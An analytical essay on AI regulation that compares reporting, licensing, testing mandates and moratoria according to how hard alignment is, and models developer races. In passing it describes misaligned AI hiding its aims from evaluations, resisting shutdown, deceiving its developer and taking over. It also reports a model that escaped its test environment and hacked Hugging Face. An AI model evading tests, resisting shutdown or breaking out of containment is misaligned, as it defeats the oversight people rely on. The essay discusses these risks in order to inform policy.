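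Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, are more favourable to reporting, although sceptical of much other AI regulation. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they found that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could each fail to reduce the harm they were meant to address. They nevertheless recommended "adverse event reporting", modelled on the systems through which American agencies collect reports of drug reactions and cyberattacks. The agency that received a report could pass it to an existing regulator or identify a gap between regulators. Light registration would help officials find other models likely to have the same fault. They argue that this would take relatively few resources, and that without it only a few self-interested companies know the risks.

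This case is strongest for harms that recur. If a medical AI misdiagnoses patients, a regulator can learn from the early cases and prevent later ones. No one would be left to learn from an extinction, so if alignment is unsolved, the value of reporting depends on whether weaker systems fail in similar ways first. In the AGI Corp story, methods that worked on weaker systems failed on the strongest one, which is a reason to doubt that weaker systems will always fail first.

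The agency also needs staff who can understand the reports it receives, but Guha and colleagues reported in 2023 that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs. If New York's new office receives a report that a model has deceived its developer, it will need experts to judge whether the deception is a crude malfunction or an early sign of something like Planner. If nobody in the field knows how to correct the behaviour, even an expert agency can do little except order the company to stop.

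Rules that require companies to disclose large training runs in advance do even less by themselves. Dickens doesn't see what such disclosure would accomplish alone, though a government that wanted to restrict training would need it. Soares, writing for MIRI, was more enthusiastic about such measures. He called reporting to government "clearly good", and thought that being able to know who is building AI, and whether they follow basic precautions, was the key infrastructure for dealing with bigger problems later.

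### A licence needs a standard

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the full article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), distinguishes technical from institutional feasibility. A rule is technically feasible if experts agree on engineering solutions that would implement it, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to design it and carry it out. A licence that certified very capable systems as aligned would fail the technical test while alignment was unsolved, because experts would have no agreed way to tell which systems qualified. It might also fail the institutional test, since the 2023 brief estimated that setting up a licensing agency, its criteria and its tests would take months, if not years.

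A regulator without a direct measure of safety has to use substitutes. One is a threshold for the computing power used in training. Guha and colleagues point out that a developer could build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and that a small model might be dangerous anyway. Another substitute is an auditor's certificate, but if standards are vague and companies pay their auditors, the auditors may approve systems without real scrutiny. Guha and colleagues propose that government oversee the auditors, as an American board already does in accounting. Such oversight would make audits more honest, but auditors still couldn't certify alignment without a test for it.

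A licence may be weak evidence of safety if the regulator's assessment misses most unsafe systems. Suppose half of the systems that apply are unsafe, and the assessment rejects 20% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Then 46% of the licensed systems will be unsafe, compared with 50% of all applicants. If the assessment rejected 70% of the unsafe ones instead, the figure would be 24%. The weaker assessment does a little good if everyone understands how weak it is, but it could do harm if people treat a licence as proof of safety.

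Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this kind of mistake the "false sense of security problem". They worry that technical alignment work, including evaluations, may persuade people that the risk is low and so lead them to neglect other precautions. The same worry applies to a law that makes an evaluation official, because more people will rely on the result. The pessimist in the example expects testing to prevent about 3% of the catastrophes from misaligned AI. If a licence led companies to abandon internal monitoring that would have prevented 5% of these catastrophes, the law would make matters worse. If testing prevented 35%, as the optimist expects, the law could cause much larger losses of this kind and still reduce the risk overall.

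Guest and colleagues suggest that outside auditors should check whether particular systems are aligned, that researchers should say whether a method will still work on more capable systems, and that developers should remain able to reverse a deployment. A government could require all of this before anyone had solved alignment. Being able to reverse a deployment helps less, however, if the system can resist being switched off.

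They also argue for licensing based on what they call the "dangerous valley problem". Progress in alignment may make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society, because the developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. A regulator could block the release with only a rough estimate of the risk, since a company might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe that is plainly unacceptable to everyone else. But this advantage disappears if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 50% one.

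A licensing law could avoid the need for a reliable test by placing the burden of proof on the developer, so that ignorance about a model's safety would count against the application. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development halt if a developer cannot do so. For example, a developer might have to explain why the absence of a warning sign in one model means the next model will be safe.

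If alignment is very hard, no honest application could succeed, and the licensing law would in effect be a moratorium. It would need a regulator willing to refuse every company, perhaps for many years. Soares considered requiring developers to show, to a demanding standard, that they understand how their models work before they build larger ones. He mostly thought this not worth pursuing because it would be so hard for a regulator to administer. He also doubted that companies or regulators could judge progress in alignment.

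### Rules that might add to the danger

The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses short fictional scenes to argue that regulation could raise the risk of extinction. In one, a safety researcher worries about abilities she has not fully explored in a new model. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's slightly worse recognition of people with facial tattoos, because the law requires a fix for that and doesn't cover her concern. In another, a regulator refuses a small team the computing power for a harmless interpretability experiment while approving huge requests from defence contractors. The scenes aren't meant as predictions, but the author strongly expects more than one such pattern to occur if heavy regulation passes.

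The threshold model can show how much this would matter, though the scenes are not evidence of how often it would happen. Suppose compliance work with no safety value took up a tenth of researchers' time, reducing three years of safety work to 2.7. The chance of solving alignment in time would fall by about 3.6 percentage points for a forecaster whose median estimate is that alignment needs five years of safety work, by 2.4 points if the median is one year, and by less than 0.1 points if it is fifty. People who think alignment is extremely hard have little reason to worry about losing research time in this way.

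Regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the rules, could do harm in other ways. In a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, another critical essay, the researcher Richard Ngo said he had seen little writing from supporters of regulation on how capture might increase extinction risk. Another commenter said that supporters admit regulation often goes wrong but believe the world is in even more danger without it. That position is reasonable for someone who expects disaster by default, but it doesn't justify choosing a particular rule when a better one is available.

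### Which defences survive if alignment is very hard

Supporters of standards would start with an if-then commitment, even if the test behind it is imperfect. For example, if a model seems able to copy itself and keep running without human help, the developer will not release it or build a larger one without strong evidence that it is secure and aligned. Under this plan, a few leading companies adopt the standard voluntarily, and customers and staff press the others to follow. Government later hires the people who wrote the standard and makes it legally binding. Even a rule that companies can partly evade makes careless scaling harder, and it creates a large financial reward for anyone who finds an alignment method good enough to satisfy it.

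METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish frontier AI safety policies, and that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. These policies reduce what a new law can add, because companies would run some of the required tests without it. A law might matter more later, when a company wants to release a model that has failed its tests. Dickens expects companies to drop their policies once the policies become inconvenient. If he is right, whether a standard is legally binding matters more than what it contains.

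The argument for standards is persuasive if alignment is moderately difficult, because somewhat more effort could then be decisive. It is much weaker if alignment is very hard, because no one will claim the reward and a company that follows the standard carefully will still not know how to make its system safe. The standard would still cause some delay, but a short delay achieves little at that level of difficulty.

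Evaluations are easier to defend as a way to produce evidence that persuades governments to act more forcefully. For this purpose, a test doesn't have to catch every dangerous system. Suppose developers build five models that share a serious flaw but are too weak to cause a catastrophe. If each model is tested once and each test has a 20% chance of exposing the flaw, the chance that at least one test succeeds is 67%. This assumes that the tests are independent. If all five models conceal the flaw in the same way, five tests may be little better than one. Soares, despite his view of alignment, thought evaluations were valuable mainly because they could make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. Barnett and Thiergart likewise think that worrying results can build support for restrictions.

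This indirect effect can be larger than the direct one. The direct effect lowered the pessimist's estimate of total risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If the same law also raised the chance of an enforced halt by 10 percentage points, and a halt would lower total risk by 8 points, the law would reduce risk by another 0.8 points. For an expert who thinks a halt would achieve nothing, this indirect effect is zero.

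Test results can also delay a halt. A test that catches one in five dangerous systems clears the other four, and officials who trust those results may put off a halt they would otherwise have ordered. Weak laws also don't reliably lead to stronger ones. Dickens looked for research on whether small measures make people more willing to accept large ones and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 review with mixed results. He notes that legislators might instead decide that the existing rules are enough.

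Reporting rules can also build state capacity, which is useful however hard alignment is, because a government that wants to stop dangerous development must know who is doing it and where. That knowledge helps only if the government acts on it, so a pessimist about alignment should value reporting as a contribution to some later measure.

Most experts are uncertain how hard alignment is, so the argument for standards still has some force for them. Suppose an expert thinks that 70% of the risk from misaligned AI lies in worlds where alignment is very hard and 30% in worlds where it is moderately hard. Using the two sets of figures from the chain, the expert should expect the testing law to prevent about 12% of that risk, with about 85% of the benefit coming from the moderate worlds. Someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard could therefore support the law mainly because they might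 be wrong.

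## How harder alignment shifts expected benefit from mandates to moratoria

Researchers at MIRI doubt that anyone will soon learn to align a superintelligence, or that tests would expose one that hid its aims. They want governments to build the means to monitor AI development everywhere and, if necessary, to stop it. This would take far more skill and cooperation than running a licensing office. They expect more from a halt than from a mandate because a halt can work even if nobody knows how to make a dangerous system safe.

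### Two extra years or forty

In the threshold model, the mandate raised the time for safety work from three years to five. Suppose governments instead enforce a 40-year halt, giving researchers 43 years, and the forecasters are as confident in their estimates as before.

| Median difficulty | Gain from 2 more years, in points | Gain from 40 more years, in points | Halt's gain divided by mandate's |
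|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.2 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 19.5 | 68.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 years | 5.4 | 74.9 | 14 |
| 50 years | 0.8 | 43.8 | 53 |
| 200 years | 0.01 | 6.2 | about 600 |

If a forecaster's median estimate for solving alignment is one year, the halt achieves less than twice as much as the mandate, because the mandate's three years would probably be enough. At a median of fifty years, the halt achieves about 53 times as much. The halt's gain peaks at about 82 points, at a median of 11 years, and then declines. Someone who thinks alignment will take centuries should expect little even from a 40-year halt, and would need one with no fixed end.

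The comparison looks different for people who agree on the size of the danger. Three experts in an earlier example each put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10%, but their median estimates of alignment's difficulty were 1, 5 and 50 years. They expected the mandate to reduce the risk by 6, 2.8 and 0.1 percentage points, and should expect the halt to reduce it by about 10, 9.8 and 4.4. The expert who is most pessimistic about alignment expects the least from both measures, but has by far the strongest reason to prefer the halt. People may therefore favor a moratorium because they expect little from the alternatives.

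These results depend on how sure people are of their estimates. Cotton-Barratt's rule for a problem of unknown difficulty requires a much wider spread. If the forecasters follow it, the halt is worth about 4 times as much as the mandate at a median of one year and 6.5 times as much at a median of fifty years. Someone who has little idea how hard alignment is therefore has a reason to prefer the halt, but raising or lowering their best guess should barely change the comparison.

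In the model, a halt's benefit depends only on whether alignment has succeeded when development resumes. But nobody builds the dangerous system during the halt. A forecaster asked for the probability of catastrophe by 2050 could conclude that a halt lasting until then would remove nearly all the risk from future systems, even if alignment were impossible and disaster would follow as soon as the halt ended.

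### An off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) set out MIRI's case for a worldwide halt on frontier AI. They think that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, that developers have no robust means of controlling it, and that loss of control is the default outcome. They want the halt to last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without a catastrophe. Reaching that confidence might take decades.

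Barnett and Scher's first goal is what they call an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments halt AI development when they decided to. They don't insist that the halt begin at once. Much of the machinery would consist of monitoring advanced chips and the data centres that use them. Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the alignment problem should want an off switch too, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

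Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. They rate the risk of loss of control as low under a halt, medium if countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and high if either the US government races to build advanced AI itself or private development continues with limited government intervention. These ratings are judgements without probabilities. None of the four futures includes a demanding national licensing law, so the ratings do not show how much they think such a law would achieve.

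Barnett and Scher's argument for a halt depends mostly on how hard alignment is. They rate the risk of misuse as low under both a government project and a halt, so misuse alone would give them no reason to choose the halt. They reject the government project mainly because it would probably lose control of its own system, start a war or leave too much power in a few hands. Short timelines add urgency because governments would need to build the off switch before anyone needed it. They concede that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They also rate the risk of a bad permanent outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium even under a halt.

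### How long a halt could last

The 40-year calculation assumes that the halt holds and that researchers use the time well. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, the gains would be about 13, 53 and 9 points at medians of 1, 5 and 50 years. The forecaster with the 5-year median would keep more than three-quarters of the benefit, but the one with the 50-year median would keep only a fifth. A halt that lasted all 40 years but made research only a quarter as productive would produce the same gains.

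*AI 2040* describes a ten-year slowdown, called Plan A, and treats a halt of many decades as unlikely to hold. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives several reasons for not planning on fifty years. Arms control treaties tend to break down. The last major one between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The scenario's team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, but a government that hid the rest might be able to build a decisive system after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until someone could train a dangerous model on equipment that no inspector would notice.

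Some supporters of a full shutdown reply that countries could agree by treaty to dismantle the chip supply chain and destroy many existing chips. If the treaty then failed, they would resume the race with less computing power than before. Plan A includes a milder version, in which new data centres would either have kill switches controlled by the rival country or be built in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

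For someone who expects alignment to be hard, a decade would help much more if researchers could get more done in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, explained the plan to Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He thinks alignment will take years because a clever misaligned system can hide its faults until it is too late, and because developers will probably have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence. He would expect a decade to be too short if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each as able as a human expert and thinking a hundred times faster, could solve the problem in a few years. Under Plan A, developers therefore keep going until their AIs roughly match top human experts, in the mid-2030s, and then pause. If they still haven't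 solved alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In the threshold model, this means each calendar year yields many years of work. If AI researchers made each year of a ten-year slowdown as productive as ten years at today's pace, a forecaster whose median estimate is that alignment needs fifty years of work at today's pace would expect a gain of 76 points instead of 9.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A will work. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he says that humans working with AI systems on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks methods like today's probably cannot safely lead to superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen if they were told this. He prefers what the Plan A scenario calls Plan S, a complete shutdown, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades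 world leaders to switch. The scenario is sympathetic to Plan S but predicts that such an agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. Soares therefore objects to Plan A because he thinks alignment is harder than the scenario assumes, while the scenario's objection to Plan S is mainly about feasibility.

### Difficulty and timelines together

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), a Convergence Analysis paper by Sammy Martin and colleagues, is one of two works that Barnett and Scher name as most similar to their own. It compares three strategies. Cooperative development, which includes most mandates, relies on national and international regulation, and on technology that defends against dangerous AI, to keep careful developers ahead of careless ones. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of the leading AI companies, or works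 very closely with them, and races to build aligned AI first. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier development worldwide above a certain capability level.

The paper assesses which strategy is best for each combination of alignment difficulty (on Martin's ten-level scale) and time left before AI could do any economically or scientifically important job that a person can do remotely. Its conclusions are roughly as follows.

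| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1 to 4) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (around levels 5 and 6) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Strong forms of cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
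| Very hard (level 8 and above) | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially if less than 10 years remain | Cooperative development |

Very hard alignment favours a moratorium because any transformative AI would then be likely to seek power for itself, so it would hardly matter who built it. Martin and his colleagues call a race to build AI under these conditions a "suicide race". If very little time is left before transformative AI arrives, they favour a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have no chance to prepare for misuse and upheaval. They prefer cooperative development whenever it can work, because it concentrates power the least and because a government can later tighten ordinary regulation into a moratorium much more easily than it can back out of an arms race.

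If alignment is moderately hard (the middle row), a person who loses faith in mandates might support a national AI project instead of a moratorium. Regulators may struggle to make several competing companies do rigorous alignment work, but a government running a single project could spend as much effort on it as it wanted. Barnett and Scher reject a national project because they think it would probably fail to align its own system, so the choice between a race and a halt also depends on how hard alignment is.

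The last column also looks surprising, since people who think alignment is very hard would still choose ordinary regulation if they expected powerful AI to be far away. The threshold model only partly supports this choice. For a forecaster with a median of 50 years who already expects 30 years of safety work, a 40-year halt would add about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, while a two-year delay would add about 2. The paper's argument is about when to start campaigning for a halt. A campaign now might use up political support long before the decisive period, and a new kind of AI or better relations between countries might make the halt unnecessary.

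To isolate the effects of difficulty and timelines, Martin and his colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader has no initial preference among them. They acknowledge that governments are most likely to adopt cooperative development and least likely to adopt a moratorium. They also assume that regulators can effectively require companies to test for alignment. That becomes less plausible as alignment gets harder, because evaluations are weak against a system that hides its aims. The grid may therefore make cooperative development look better than it should in the rows where alignment is harder.

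The policy expected to do more good may be the worse one to campaign for if it is much less likely to be adopted. Suppose campaigners think they are ten times as likely to win the two-year mandate as the 40-year halt. The halt is then the better goal only if they expect it to do more than ten times as much good, which in the first example requires a median difficulty estimate above about 15 years. For comparison, *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Campaigning for a halt could also do harm. Martin and his colleagues warn that a moratorium that slowed only the most careful developers might be much worse than none.

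### Greenblatt's plans

In October 2025, Greenblatt sketched five plans that differ in political will instead of alignment difficulty. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company that uses its lead of two to nine months to make its systems safe. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from management. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the main task is to create the political will for a better plan. The takeover risks of 7% and 75% mentioned earlier are his estimates for Plans A and E.

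The 68-point drop in risk from Plan E to Plan A reflects differences in how companies and governments behave, as well as the effect of an international treaty. Under Plan E, developers make hardly any safety effort, and a company could move to Plan D, or even Plan C, without a new law. Under Plan A, governments take the danger seriously enough to cooperate for a decade, and they would probably also fund research, enforce rules strictly and respond quickly to warnings. Reluctant governments that signed the same treaty might achieve much less.

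A law can also fail to bring about the plan it was meant to support. If a law raised the chance of Plan A by 3 percentage points and lowered the chance of Plan E by the same amount, it would reduce the risk of takeover by about 2 points. A law that only moved the world from Plan D to Plan C would have some other effect, which can't be calculated from the figures for A and E.

Greenblatt evidently thinks that ten years of well-supported work would usually be enough, since he puts the remaining risk at only 7%. He is less pessimistic about alignment than MIRI but still highly values a long slowdown. This fits the threshold model, in which a halt helps most when alignment is of intermediate difficulty. He recommended working mainly on Plans C and D because of feasibility; both depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. In July 2026, as thezvi records, he called the *AI 2040* version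 of Plan A the best plan anyone had written up. He thought it unlikely to happen but worth pushing for.

*AI 2040* reuses the letters with somewhat different meanings, so comparisons with later estimates need care. Its Plan B is to sabotage rival projects, and its Plan D is to race. Plan C still means spending a lead on safety, but *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough draft by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, widens the lead to between one and 12 months. The draft describes a misaligned takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. It adds that the plan would also suit a government that regulated AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China or sabotaging China's projects. On this view, even strict domestic regulation leaves most of the danger, because foreign competition limits how much time it can gain.

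Even so, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely so much on American advances that slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. If so, a domestic mandate that does little by itself might make an international slowdown easier to reach.

### Rules that turn into a halt

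The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected more from rules of this kind. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he supported policies under which a company commits to stronger protective measures as its models become more capable. He thought sufficiently good policies could "dramatically reduce risk". He thought early ones, such as Anthropic's, were already reducing it somewhat, because they made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if companies could not implement those measures quickly enough. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

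Christiano also believed that a world united around minimising catastrophic risk could lower that risk significantly, and he explained why he wasn't directly calling for a pause. Feasibility therefore matters a great deal in his position, and someone can think a global halt would save more lives than any scaling policy and still work on scaling policies.

Such a policy also adjusts to the difficulty of alignment. The company pauses for as long as the protective measures take to develop, whether that is six months or 30 years, so nobody has to know in advance how hard alignment is. A fixed two-year delay is too short for the pessimist and may be unnecessary for the optimist, while a conditional pause would suit both. However, a company might wrongly believe it had passed the threshold and end the pause too soon.

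### Why optimists may oppose a pause

Some researchers who think alignment is fairly easy, such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, regard a pause as harmful. They think researchers make progress by observing how a model behaves, correcting it and checking the result. The pause that campaigners called for in 2023 would have confined this work to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which opponents of the pause said developers could already align quite well. People could still trick GPT-4 into breaking its rules, but these opponents did not count that as misalignment, comparing it to manipulating an honest person.

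One objection to a halt is that research on existing models might soon stop producing anything useful. In that case, 40 more years would add almost nothing, whether alignment needed five years of productive work or fifty. The strength of this objection depends on what kind of work is missing. Engineers who need to experiment on stronger systems can't do so during a halt. At level 8 of Martin's scale, however, the missing work is theory, which doesn't require a stronger model. Someone who thinks alignment is easy is therefore likely to expect a halt to waste time, while someone who thinks it is very hard is likely to expect the time to be useful.

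Maxwell Tabarrok renewed the objection in 2026. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he asked what anyone could have learned about making Mythos, a recent Anthropic model, safe if development had stopped in 2023. He argued that safety has improved along with capability and should keep improving because customers want AI systems that do as they are told. Larsen replied that Plan A would let companies scale quickly to the level of top human experts and pause only then. That answers much of the complaint about weak models, but not Tabarrok's other objection that governments should not restrict property rights or create powerful new institutions without a clear idea of the risks and their solutions.

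Recent incidents do not settle this dispute. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo treats this as a warning that more capable systems with longer-term goals will fail on a larger scale. An optimist could reply that developers found the problem only because they had built a model capable of causing it, and can now work on a solution. Kokotajlo answers that developers cannot learn this way from a system that hides its misalignment until it no longer needs to.

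Optimists also have less to gain from a halt. With a median of one year, 40 more years would raise the chance of success by 13.6 percentage points. If half of all alignment failures ended in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about 7 points. But people would wait four decades for whatever medicines and wealth advanced AI might have provided. The wait could be longer, because governments might never lift the ban, as may happen with bans on human cloning. The policy effect, as defined here, leaves out these losses, so someone could accept the 7-point estimate and still reasonably oppose the halt.

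Like a mandate, a halt could let a careless developer take the lead. In the earlier example of a careful company and a careless rival, the halt does more harm than good if the chance that the rival secretly builds the decisive system is above 27% at a median difficulty of one year, 73% at five years, or 99% at fifty. An optimist could easily think the chance is above 27% over 40 years of improving chips.

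## What rules add when developers race

People who think AI companies already know how to be much safer usually say competition is why they aren't. A company that spends an extra year on testing may lose to one that doesn't, so each cuts corners, expecting the others to do the same. A law that binds all of them can then leave every company better off by its own standards, since none falls behind and all face a smaller chance of disaster.

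Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma because racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a developer that understood its own interests would slow down without a law. But a developer that wrongly believes it must race will race anyway, so a law could still help.

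*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the game would last. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less than their opponent's choices and their position in the race. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are weak evidence about companies, but they suggest that replacing reckless executives with cautious ones would achieve less than reducing competitive pressure.

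### How a race determines safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety remains in such a competition. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

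The maximum μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and a modest one if they range from 0 to 5. The other important quantity is enmity, e. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

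Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

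s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

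| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger role for skill. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but the last two rows contain an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the risk comes from weak teams that win, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Going from two teams to five therefore lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind.

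In every case in the table, the race is safest when developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. If they know their own, also learning how capable their rivals are can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the enmity between them and how much skill matters.

The model also shows why competitors might welcome a rule. In the example with two teams and a 50% risk of disaster, each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI. If a law forced both to choose complete safety, each would have a 50% chance. The law would not change who won, because it would take the same amount off both scores. If only one team adopted complete safety, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 12.5%, and the probability of disaster would fall only to about 44%.

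Safety work also costs money, and the model in *To regulate or not* (2019) includes this cost as well as the delay for careful developers. A binding rule then benefits a competitor only if the lower risk is worth more to that company than the extra expense, and a company that doubts the danger may deny that it is.

### Disclosure and safety research that backfire

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety improves a team's chance of winning by more.

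Luck also changes the effect of information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or sacrifice safety to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, leaving little to luck. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

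A reporting mandate that made developers publish the capabilities of unreleased models might calm a race in which one company was well ahead, but it could make a close and decisive race worse. Confidential reports to an agency would avoid most of that danger, but companies could still overestimate each other.

Safety research can backfire too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states that choose when to deploy a risky technology. If the states are holding back the riskiest versions, research that makes those versions safer may also make states more willing to deploy them. This effect, called risk compensation, may make the research less effective than expected or even increase the total risk.

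Suppose a company can release a powerful model with a 30% chance of causing a disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it chooses the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the powerful model's risk to 15%. The company decides this is acceptable and releases the powerful model, so the risk rises from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had reduced the powerful model's risk to 3%, everyone would have been safer. A mandate that required some safety improvement in powerful models could cause the same problem, especially if passing an official test made a release easier to defend. A mandate that banned any release with a risk above 5% would prevent this, provided the regulator could measure the risk.

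### A legal floor

The simplest rule to add to a race model is a minimum safety level. Suppose competition has driven every developer down to a safety level of s = 0.4, and a law then sets the minimum at 0.8. If the probability of disaster is 1 − s, the law cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, a reduction few real policies could achieve.

That result depends on the formula's assumption that a team choosing s = 1 is certain to succeed, which means a developer can make its AI safe if it is willing to fall behind. If alignment is instead unsolved, and full effort achieves only a tenth of full safety, the disaster probability is 1 − 0.1s, and the same floor lowers it from 96% to 92%.

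In both cases the law doubles the developers' effort and removes two-thirds of the skipped-safety risk. That risk is 60 percentage points if effort works fully, but only 6 if it works a tenth as well. In the second case, another 90 points come from unsolved-alignment risk, which the law doesn't reduce. An expert who thinks full effort would achieve half of full safety should expect the law to cut the total risk from 80% to 60%.

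People who disagree about whether mandates would work can still agree on everything the race models describe, including how many corners companies cut. In the Armstrong model, making safety effort a tenth as effective does not change how much effort teams choose, because it shrinks the benefit of winning and the downside of taking risks by the same proportion. So evidence that companies are neglecting safety doesn't show how much safety more effort would have achieved. Someone who reads about a skipped test and concludes that a testing law would prevent a catastrophe is assuming that testing works well enough to prevent one.

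This kind of race model also assumes that some team always builds the AI. Suppose instead that two teams with an enmity of 1 could agree not to build it, and that each valued this outcome at 0.3. If safety effort works fully, the floor gives each team a 40% chance of success, so both prefer racing under the law to not building. If effort works only a tenth as well, each has a 4% chance and both prefer not to build. Developers with the same motives could thus support a mandate or a moratorium, depending on how difficult they believe alignment is.

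### Whether competition was the constraint in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy tests whether a company can keep to a minimum safety standard when other companies do not. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026.

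Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, for as long as it considers that lead significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with similar models can make a strong case for their safety, it also promises to delay as needed to match those competitors' protections. Similarly, a leading team in the Armstrong model takes as many precautions as its lead allows.

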